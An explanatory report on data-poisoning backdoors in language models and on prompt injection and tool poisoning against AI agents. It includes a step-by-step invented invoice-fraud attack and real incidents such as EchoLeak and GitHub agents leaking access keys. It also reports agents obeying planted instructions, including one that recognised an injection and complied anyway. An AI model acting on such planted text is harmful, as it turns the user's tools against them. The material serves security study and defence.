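A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives later training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the German backdoor weakened, quickly at first and then more slowly. Five poisoned batches near the end of a run of 143,000 batches left it partly working when training finished. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened backdoors more effectively. When all the poison came first, about 100,000 clean examples after it brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Backdoors that started equally strong faded at different speeds depending on how the poison was mixed in, but the researchers had only three such cases and drew no general rule.

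Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia. This test favours the defender, who in practice wouldn't know to train against German. Still, Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic later training. Earlier work was inconclusive. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining survived fine-tuning and preference training if they made models produce gibberish, but mostly did not if they unlocked harmful answers.

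### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

A year later, Hu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor described earlier, which makes an agent run a script from the attacker's website, could survive everything a developer does after pretraining. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so the backdoor stays useful without further access to the model. The agent in their experiments writes command-line commands, which the harness runs. The poisoned documents make up at most 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and appear at random positions.

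The researchers pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a cleaned public collection of web text. They then trained each model on unpoisoned data in three stages: fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples (roughly half of them command-line work), preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

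The poison took two forms. Demonstrations imitated chat transcripts in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The researchers put the transcripts into 32 chat formats but left out the one their own agent would use, because an attacker wouldn't know it. Declarations, described earlier, stated the rule in prose, in styles such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the documents across 20 technical fields with 500 topics each, in up to 50 styles. At a dose of 0.1%, there were about half a million declarations, averaging about 200 tokens each.

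The experiments also used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which was hidden during testing in a log excerpt or chat message attached to an unrelated task. The other was an ordinary string: any file path containing the word "anthropic". The tests used only paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts. Their main figure is the share of prompts on which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once. They also reported the success rate for a single try, which is much lower. The table gives both figures for the finished agents, averaged over three training runs, with declarations making up 0.1% of the data.

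| Model size | Ordinary path: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary path: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times, with many users, and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a path that appears throughout the day on a company's computers. The single-try rate is more useful to a user who wants to know how likely one session is to go wrong.

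The two rates also show that a minority of prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly while most never do. If every try on every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 tries would succeed on 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44% of prompts, but the observed figure is 10.5%. Differences among the three training runs explain only a small part of the gap.

The gap between the triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, probably overstates how much better ordinary strings work, because some of it may come from the difference in tasks. The path prompts were requests to set up software, where downloading a script is a natural next step. The rare-string prompts were jobs such as searching files or checking logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing.

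Later training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4 billion parameter model, attacks using ordinary paths succeeded on 30.2% of prompts right after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement training. The early rise probably occurred because fine-tuning taught the model the format for responding as an agent without correcting the false rule.

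Demonstrations of the same size hardly worked, reaching 3.2% with ordinary paths and 0.0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on clean chats easily overwrites a pattern of response, while the model treats a rule written in prose as a fact and can apply it in a new format.

Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger and scored as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks, which makes the poisoning harder to detect. Results varied widely by chance between training runs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the three runs with ordinary paths ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

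The researchers then lowered the dose for the largest model with the rare string, using one training run at each dose. At 0.1%, the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of prompts. That share was 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). A smaller dose is very unlikely to work better, so the last two figures differ by chance. The claim that the backdoor survives at 0.0005% rests on about 14 prompts out of 1,000, or roughly 22 successes in 32,000 tries. Without the trigger, the same tasks produced no successes. With 250 documents, the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, the finished agents never produced the command at any model size.

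### Number or share

Hu and colleagues' lowest dose for the largest model, 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, is about 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably made a 13 billion parameter model output gibberish in the other study, yet Hu and colleagues' attack had little effect. This may be because their backdoor had to teach a specific command, carry it into an unfamiliar chat format and survive three further stages of training. The gibberish backdoor only had to disrupt the model's output, and the researchers measured it before any later training.

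The studies also varied different things. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the corpus grew, which separates the effect of number from that of share. In Hu and colleagues' main experiments the corpus stayed at 100 billion tokens, so any change in the share was also a change in the number. They also trained some smaller models on smaller corpora, but only once each, and most of those results were at or near zero. Their clearest finding about scale is that larger models learned the backdoor better when all three were trained on the same amount of clean text. In the gibberish experiment the larger models also had more clean text, and the result was roughly level. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each poisoned example, which makes up for any dilution.

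Two fine-tuning studies from 2026 support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call, using 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. Clean data still mattered because it taught the model to make the hidden call only when the trigger was present. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model began to make the call without the trigger, which would expose the attack.

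*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many of them produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

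In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists show that the task doesn't, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, and *q* measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give *L* ≈ 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. However much clean data a developer adds, *L* cannot exceed 1/(1 + *c*/*n*ₚ), which depends only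 on the number of poisoned examples.

The minimum number of poisoned examples was about 500 for one model and a few thousand for another. Dilution weakened the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The researchers fine-tuned only two small language models and did not test pretraining, where poison is usually far sparser than that. Souly and colleagues found no such weakening in pretraining, but their backdoor used a trigger phrase that ordinary text would rarely contain.

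*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a more abstract explanation using a network with a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can't adapt what it responds to, the trigger strength an attacker needs grows as the poisoned share *π* shrinks, in proportion to *π*^(−1/2). If the neuron can adapt, it becomes a detector for the trigger, and the exponent becomes −1/4. Cutting the share 10,000-fold then requires a trigger 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times. The share still matters in this model, but much less than older estimates assumed. It is an open question how well this result applies to large language models.

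Share does seem to matter for a different kind of attack, one that makes a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured how much perplexity rose on clean text. The relative increase followed a power law,

Δ(*ε*) ≈ *C ε*ᵃ

with an exponent *a* that was not a whole number. This was a surprise. At the end of ideal training the weights sit at the bottom of a valley in the error. A little poison moves them a distance proportional to *ε*, and near the bottom of a valley the error rises with the square of the distance. That would make *a* equal to 2, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues attribute the departure to rare examples that carry much of what a model learns, which makes it hard to limit the influence of poison without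 also losing useful data.

The exponent changed with model size and during training, so the results give no single rule for how much damage a given share of poison does. The experiments also used larger doses than backdoor studies do and did not directly test whether the amount of poison or its share of the data matters more. But it makes sense that the two attacks differ, because clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does little to contradict the backdoor, whereas every clean token counteracts general damage.

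The number of poisoned examples therefore looks like a better measure for backdoors than their share of the training data. The number needed ranges from about 50 for a one-word reply to about 1,000 for a hidden tool call, and getting an agent to still run an attacker's command after full training may take far more. The evidence is thinnest for preference training. The 2023 study of dishonest raters found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data did not produce a backdoor that worked on harmful requests in general. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the 5% could reflect a required number as easily as a required share.

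### What a real training run would change

The largest model in either pretraining study had 13 billion parameters, and commercial frontier models are much larger. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size throughout the range they tested. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or harder behaviours. Developers also increasingly add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how well the effects of poisoning survive it.

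Both teams added their poison directly to the training data, after any filtering. A real attacker's documents would first have to get through the filters, and Graf and colleagues attach this condition to the finding that a few documents are enough. At the 0.13% success rate they estimate for comments on random web pages, an attacker would need about 1.9 million attempts to place the 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' lowest dose, and nearly 400 million to place the half million that produced the 92.7% result. Choosing only pages with open comment sections would cut both numbers of attempts about thirtyfold.

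Developers who rewrite their training data tend to remove gibberish and keep prose like the declarations, so a backdoor that uses gibberish may be harder to get into the data, even though it is easier to plant in a model.

Neither team posted poison on the live web or attacked a deployed product. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the agent's output contained the attacker's command, without running it on a real machine. According to an automated judge, 98.5% of sampled commands from the ordinary-path tests would have downloaded and run the script if pasted into a terminal. In a real product, whether the commands ran would depend on the harness.

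## What tool-use exploitation is and how an agent is turned against its user

In tool-use exploitation, an attacker causes an agent to use its legitimate tools and permissions for the attacker's purpose, usually by placing instructions in something the agent reads. The attacker can do harm this way without poisoning the model behind the agent.

An agent can be turned against its user while every component works as its developers built it to. The mail server delivers a message, the model produces a well-formed tool call, the harness sends the call with a valid password, and the service at the other end carries it out. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of access control in multi-agent systems, describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Someone else is using the authority that the user gave the agent.

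Developers train models to give planted text less weight, so a model that follows such text is arguably not working as built. But they release models knowing that this training will sometimes fail.

### The confused deputy

This problem was known to security engineers long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own system folder, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same folder held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging notes. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that folder,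 and the notes replaced the billing records.

Hardy argued that the code that wrote the notes was correct when the programmer wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to write to it. To direct the notes to the billing file, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

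An email assistant is a deputy in the same sense. Its owner lets it read and send mail, while the sender of an incoming message has no right to do anything but send it. If the assistant follows an instruction in the message, it uses the owner's authority on the sender's behalf. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping two records for every tool call, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of text came from. An inbox belongs in the first as something the agent may use and in the second as a source of strangers' text. Ordinary access checks use only the first record.

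The comparison has limits. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that Hardy's compiler was confused about whom it was serving, whereas an agent serves one user throughout and the uncertainty is about what that user wanted. Hardy could also fix the compiler by giving it a way to keep its two authorities separate. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable" because nothing in its design separates instructions from data.

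### One attack, step by step

Suppose the owner of the small firm described at the start has also connected the firm's email assistant to its invoicing program, so that the assistant can look up debts and, when the owner asks, update the company's own details.

1. The attacker emails the firm's public address about an unpaid invoice. Further down, in the tone of a routine office note, the message describes a new bank account that must go into the invoicing program before any reminders go out. The mail server checks whether the sender's address is genuine and looks for spam, viruses and dangerous links. It finds none.
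2. The next morning the owner asks the assistant to chase unpaid invoices. The model responds with a mail search, which the harness runs under the owner's login. The mail server sees the owner's account reading the owner's mail.
3. The harness adds the messages it found, including the attacker's, to the model's input. No access check happens here, because the text is only moving around inside the application.
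4. The model responds with a call to the tool that updates the company's details. The harness checks that this tool is on the assistant's list, and it is.
5. The call contains an account number. The harness checks that the required fields are present and that the number has the right format. The account belongs to the attacker, but the number is well formed.
6. The invoicing program receives the request with the assistant's access key. The key is valid and permits updates, so the program saves the new account and logs a change by the firm's assistant.
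7. The assistant then does what the owner asked. It sends reminders to the right customers for the right amounts, with the attacker's account number at the bottom. The customers pay, and their banks see transfers that the account holders approved themselves.

A check at step 5 that compared the account number with the firm's approved list would have stopped this attack. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this per-call authorisation and looked for it in the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are acceptable.

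To demonstrate the gap, he fed LangChain a fixed model output that proposed sending a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain carried out the proposal on a simulated payment system. Developers can add the missing check themselves, so he describes it as a weakness in the defaults and doesn't claim a CVE. Stripe's servers may also do checks that aren't in its public code.

### Instructions in content

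The invented attack is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker hid instructions in content that the model reads. Almost any content can carry such instructions. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate's CV includes hidden text telling the model to approve the application.

An attacker's wording greatly affects whether a model attempts the harmful action. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a companion benchmark that compared blunt instructions with ones that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task. The second approach raised the rate at which Mistral Large attempted an unauthorised call from 2.7% to 45.9%, and raised GLM-4.7's rate from 28.3% to 100%. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for fifteen flagship models. Companies often choose cheaper models for high-volume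 work, so the flagship figure may understate the risk in real deployments.

### Tool poisoning and the Model Context Protocol

Attackers can also put instructions into the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026), is the common standard for connecting tools to AI applications. Before that, developers usually had to write a separate connection for each tool. Now a developer can offer a tool by writing an MCP server, a program that runs on the user's computer or remotely, and any application that supports the protocol can use it. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

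Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, describes the exchange between an application and a server. The application requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. Applications normally put all of this into the model's input. When the model responds with a tool call, the application passes it to the server and adds the result to the input. The server's author can therefore add text to the model's input through the descriptions, before the user has asked for anything, and later through the results.

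One form of tool poisoning puts attacker instructions in a tool's description. For example, a clock tool's description might also tell the model to open a private file before checking the time. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the poisoned tool never runs. Its description changes how the model uses a different tool that comes from an honest server. If the clock tool worked this way, a monitor watching it for suspicious activity would find no calls to it.

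The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but that person typically sees the call and not the description that prompted it. Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, such as a read-only label, which applications must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. The previous edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), stated that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles, so they depend on whoever builds the application.

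Malicious instructions that work in a web page or search result may not work in a tool description. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) copied instructions from a benchmark of hostile tool results into tool descriptions. On one small model, Qwen3-8b with reasoning mode on, the copied instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for instructions written as descriptions. The researchers suggest this is because a tool result is the most recent text in the model's input, while a description sits among many others and has little effect unless it states when to act.

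### Manipulating which tool the agent picks

An agent with several tools chooses among them largely by their names and descriptions. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that attackers can steer this choice by planting false tool documentation. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this on WebMCP, a newer protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to a visiting agent. They assumed the attacker controls a script the page loads from another company, such as an advertiser.

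When the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the real one loaded, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the malicious tool every time. The agents then finished the user's task in only 17% of runs, so a user would probably have noticed something was wrong. In another attack, the script added a tool whose description presented it as a required step. This worked 59% of the time on average (38% for Claude, 78% for GPT-5.4), and the agents still completed 81% of the tasks.

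In a further test, a malicious tool with a neutral description received no calls. Labelling the same tool as read-only, with no other changes, raised the average success rate to 87%. The MCP specification tells applications to distrust this kind of annotation.

### Memory and chains of tools

Attackers can also use notes planted in an agent's memory, as described earlier. These are hard to trace because a user who checks only what the agent read on the day it misbehaved would find nothing unusual.

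Other attacks combine several tools. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in a calendar event. The agent read the event through a calendar server and followed the instructions using a different tool that ran code on the user's computer. According to the post, the danger depends on the combination of tools in a session, since users routinely connect tools from several servers and no server has information about the others. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alone, but much riskier when the agent also has a tool that can post to the internet.

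Some newer systems have the model write a single program that calls all the tools it needs, which greatly shortens the model's input. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines the security consequences. If the program fails, the harness shows the model the error message and the model writes a new version. An attacker who controls a tool can influence that new version by putting instructions in the tool's error messages.

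### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a simple way to judge whether an agent is exposed to data theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three things that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could influence
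- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data away.

An outward channel is easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a web address can leak data by including it in the address. A single connection can also satisfy all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports written by anyone, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

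Ordinary users can apply the test without knowing anything about the model. Removing any one of the three stops the theft, although an agent without private data or outside content is often of little use. The test covers only theft. The invoice attack took no private information and needed only untrusted content and a tool that could change a record. Deleting somebody's files would need no more than that. David C gives a broader rule for consequences, which is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model.

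### How often tool poisoning works

Wang, Gao and colleagues built their benchmark on 45 real MCP servers offering 353 tools. For each test, they added a poisoned tool to a server's list and gave the model an ordinary request. Some poisoned descriptions imitated a common tool, such as a clock, and contained an instruction to take a harmful action before using it. Others were presented as a background process, such as a security check that applied to every file operation. A third group was meant to make the model call the tool the user wanted but with one input changed, such as the recipient of an email. The researchers report 1,348 test cases, though their counts for the three designs add up to 1,497.

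An attack was counted as successful if the model responded with the harmful call to one of the server's legitimate tools. The average success rate across 20 model configurations was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Altering an input worked best, at 46.7%, probably because the model still made the call the user wanted, with only one value wrong. Models rarely refused outright. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so less than 3% of the time. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text.

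These were models from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmark didn't execute the calls. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (July 2026), Shaikh and Montaruli addressed both points and also asked whether a framework, the ready-made software developers use to build a harness, offers any protection. They combined 18 models, 45 attacks and 12 set-ups, 11 with a framework and one that called the model directly.

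Each agent was connected to an honest server, which had tools for reading files and sending web requests, and to a malicious one. A folder contained a planted secret, and a test server stood in for the attacker's server. An attack counted as successful if a request reached the test server or if the agent issued a call that carried out the attacker's instruction, such as reading the secret file. Of 9,720 combinations, 9,215 gave a usable result, and attacks succeeded in 2,113 of these (22.9%).

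The overall rate depends on which models the researchers happened to include, and the differences between models were very large:

| Model | Successful attacks | Usable trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
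| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Frameworks mattered much less. Nine of the 12 set-ups had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, including the one with no framework. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 of the attacks before they reached the model. AG2 had the lowest, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing request. Smolagents had the highest, 34.4%, perhaps because it presents tools to the model as program code. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any of them.

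The planted secret reached the test server in 255 trials, about 2.8% of the total. That figure understates the danger. In another 1,067 successful attacks, the agent passed the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools, which the researchers had built to record the call and send nothing. A real attacker's tool could have sent whatever data it received. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

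Success also varied by where the instructions were placed. Attacks on the values in a tool call succeeded in 51.9% of trials, ordinary poisoned descriptions in 27.2%, and memory poisoning in 11.5%. The memory figure is hard to interpret because every test was a single exchange, and planted notes are dangerous mainly because they remain for later exchanges.

Wang, Gao and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often easier to exploit because they follow instructions better. For example, turning on reasoning raised the rate of successful attacks on Qwen3-8b from 14.0% to 41.8%. The newer results don't support this as a general rule. The latest Anthropic models tested were far more resistant than their predecessors, while Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2. A model must be capable enough to carry out a planted instruction, but its developer can also train it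 to ignore such instructions.

Low success rates for a fixed set of attacks don't show how a model would fare against someone who keeps adjusting the attack. Shaikh and Montaruli used published techniques, which newer models may have seen in training. Li and colleagues used a language model to rewrite poisoned descriptions repeatedly in response to feedback, which raised the success rate against GPT-3.5-turbo from 48.2% to 84.2%. They tested only older models, so the effect on a model like Claude Fable 5 is unknown.

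### Jailbreaking, code flaws and mistakes

In jailbreaking, a user persuades a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Willison distinguishes this from prompt injection and says that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore both, because they don't much care if a chatbot gives somebody a recipe for napalm. The two differ in whose authority the agent uses. A jailbreaker gets forbidden text out of a model without using anyone else's permissions.

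*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a harder case, in which an employee asks a company's agent for everybody's salaries. The employee may not open the personnel database, but the agent may, and it answers. This is tool-use exploitation, with the company as the victim, because the employee has used authority that the company gave only to the agent. It resembles jailbreaking in that the user typed the request openly. It is also arguably a configuration flaw, since the company could make the agent run such searches with the employee's own permissions. In the reverse case, a user pastes a paragraph from a website into the chat without noticing the instructions inside, so a stranger's instructions arrive in the user's own message.

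One way to distinguish tool-use exploitation from a code flaw in the tool is to imagine sending the tool the same request without a model. If the tool still does something its developer never meant any caller to do, such as opening a file outside its permitted folder, the flaw is conventional. MCP servers have many such flaws, but Felendler and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers in which only three of the eight vulnerability types were conventional bugs.

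Web requests are difficult to classify as either tool-use exploitation or conventional code flaws. Server-side request forgery is a conventional flaw that lets an attacker make a server contact an address the attacker chooses. *Silent Egress* studied agents that read a hostile page and then send the user's data to an address the page supplies, which has much the same effect. If the tool is meant to fetch any address the model requests, it has worked as designed, and the attack is exploitation. If the developer had promised to limit the tool to the company's own site and forgot to check the address, it would be a code flaw. By the same reasoning, the WebMCP attack that took over a tool's name is closer to a conventional flaw, since the model chose the right name but the page supplied the wrong tool.

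A backdoored agent, like the one Hu and colleagues trained to run an attacker's script, involves both data poisoning and tool-use exploitation. Poisoning gave the model the behaviour, and the agent's tools let it do damage. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a harness checking each call would receive the same request whether it came from a backdoor or from a hostile email.

Agents also make mistakes without an attacker, such as deleting the wrong folder when a user asks them to tidy up, and these fall outside the definition. The difference is less clear if a colleague emails the owner to say that the March invoices can probably go, and the assistant reads the message and deletes them. The assistant has treated somebody else's words as an order, as it did with the false bank details, but the colleague only meant to make a suggestion. Hardy's original case, the source of the term "confused deputy",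 may also have been an accident, because he doesn't record why a customer gave the compiler the name of the billing file.

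## Attacks on deployed agents and how vendors handled them

The invoice attack in the previous section is invented, but researchers have carried out similar attacks on widely used products. In the cases below, some vendors fixed the flaw and gave it a public identifier, while others paid the researcher and told users little or nothing.

### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails and files and adding relevant passages to the model's input. Anyone who can email an employee can get text into that input. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered EchoLeak, an attack that used one crafted email. If Copilot fetched the email while answering a question, instructions hidden in it made the model collect private data from its input and put the data into a web address on the attacker's server.

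Willison (2025) pointed out in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. These attacks often need the user to click a link, but EchoLeak did not. Aim Labs blamed design flaws typical of assistants that search private documents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The fault lay in the combination of model and harness. The harness put a stranger's email next to confidential files, the model followed the instructions in the email, and the harness let the resulting address through. Microsoft had defences at several of these points. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack bypassed a series of them, including a classifier trained to spot planted instructions and a filter that removes links.

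Aim Labs reported the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers did not need to install anything, and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711 with a critical rating. Microsoft's advisory called the problem "AI command injection", and the company found no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. The public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, has a dash instead of an affected version. Microsoft runs one copy of Copilot for all customers, so no customer could have been using an older version.

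### Semantic Kernel: a city name that runs as code

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. Its Python version can hold a small searchable database in memory and give the model a tool for searching it. Microsoft (2026) built a demonstration agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the search tool with the city set to "Paris", and the tool discards hotels elsewhere before comparing the rest with the request by meaning.

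To filter by city, the tool pasted the city name into a line of Python and ran it. A "city" that contained a closing quotation mark followed by more code would run as part of the program. The framework's developers had foreseen this and checked each line before running it. They allowed only one kind of expression, rejected a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's security researchers got past the check using names that weren't on the list. With a single prompt, they made the agent's computer open its calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker could have run any program. In a real attack, the prompt could have come from anything the agent reads.

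Microsoft blamed the framework and said the model had behaved as designed by turning language into a structured call. This is convincing because the tool would still run the code if a person sent it the same city name directly, which makes this a conventional flaw by the test in the previous section. The model mattered because it carried a stranger's text to a tool the stranger couldn't otherwise reach.

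Version 1.39.4 of Semantic Kernel replaced the list of forbidden names with a short list of permitted operations. GitHub published CVE-2026-26030 on Microsoft's behalf on 19 February 2026. CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) classes it as code injection, as HiddenLayer did the ChromaDB flaw. Microsoft issued its own notice on 10 March and a full explanation on 7 May. It also told users how to check for attacks that happened before they upgraded, by searching the affected computer's logs for unexpected programs that the agent had started.

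The same post covers CVE-2026-25592, in the framework's .NET edition. Semantic Kernel can run code written by the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud. Developers had a function for copying files from the sandbox to the agent's computer. A stray label in the code also offered that function to the model as a tool, with no limit on where it could save a file. As with Hardy's compiler, this gave the function authority that its author hadn't planned for. Planted instructions could make the model write a malicious program in the sandbox and copy it into the Windows startup folder, whose programs run when a user signs in. Microsoft removed the label and added a check on file locations for developers who call the function themselves.

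### Comment and Control: coding agents on GitHub

Outsiders can propose a code change to a project's GitHub repository, called a pull request, or report a problem, called an issue. GitHub Actions runs programs automatically when either happens, and maintainers now use it to run AI agents that review changes and sort issues. The repository's access keys are often available to those programs.

*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three such agents. Guan developed two of the attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The name is a pun on "command and control", the servers attackers use to direct machines they have broken into. In these attacks, GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys. In most cases, opening a pull request or an issue started the agent without any request from the victim.

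Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review looks for security problems in proposed code changes. Its harness copied the title of each pull request directly into the model's input, let the agent run any command and gave it access to every key in its environment. Guan wrote a title with instructions to run commands. Claude ran them and published the keys as a "security finding" in its review, where anyone could read them.

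Guan reported this in October 2025 through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic first asked whether the method could steal access keys as well as run harmless commands, and Guan showed that it could. In November the company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid him $100. Anthropic blocked the one command he had used to list the keys. Guan points out that other methods can get the same information, so the attack still works in principle, though he didn't try a full bypass after the fix. Anthropic told him that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its documentation now advises using the product only on pull requests from trusted people.

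Google's Gemini CLI Action answers GitHub issues. The researchers added text that imitated a section of trusted instructions, and Gemini posted its own access key as a public comment. Google paid them $1,337. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had responded by adding warnings to the model's standing instructions, which left the agent with the same tools as before (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*).

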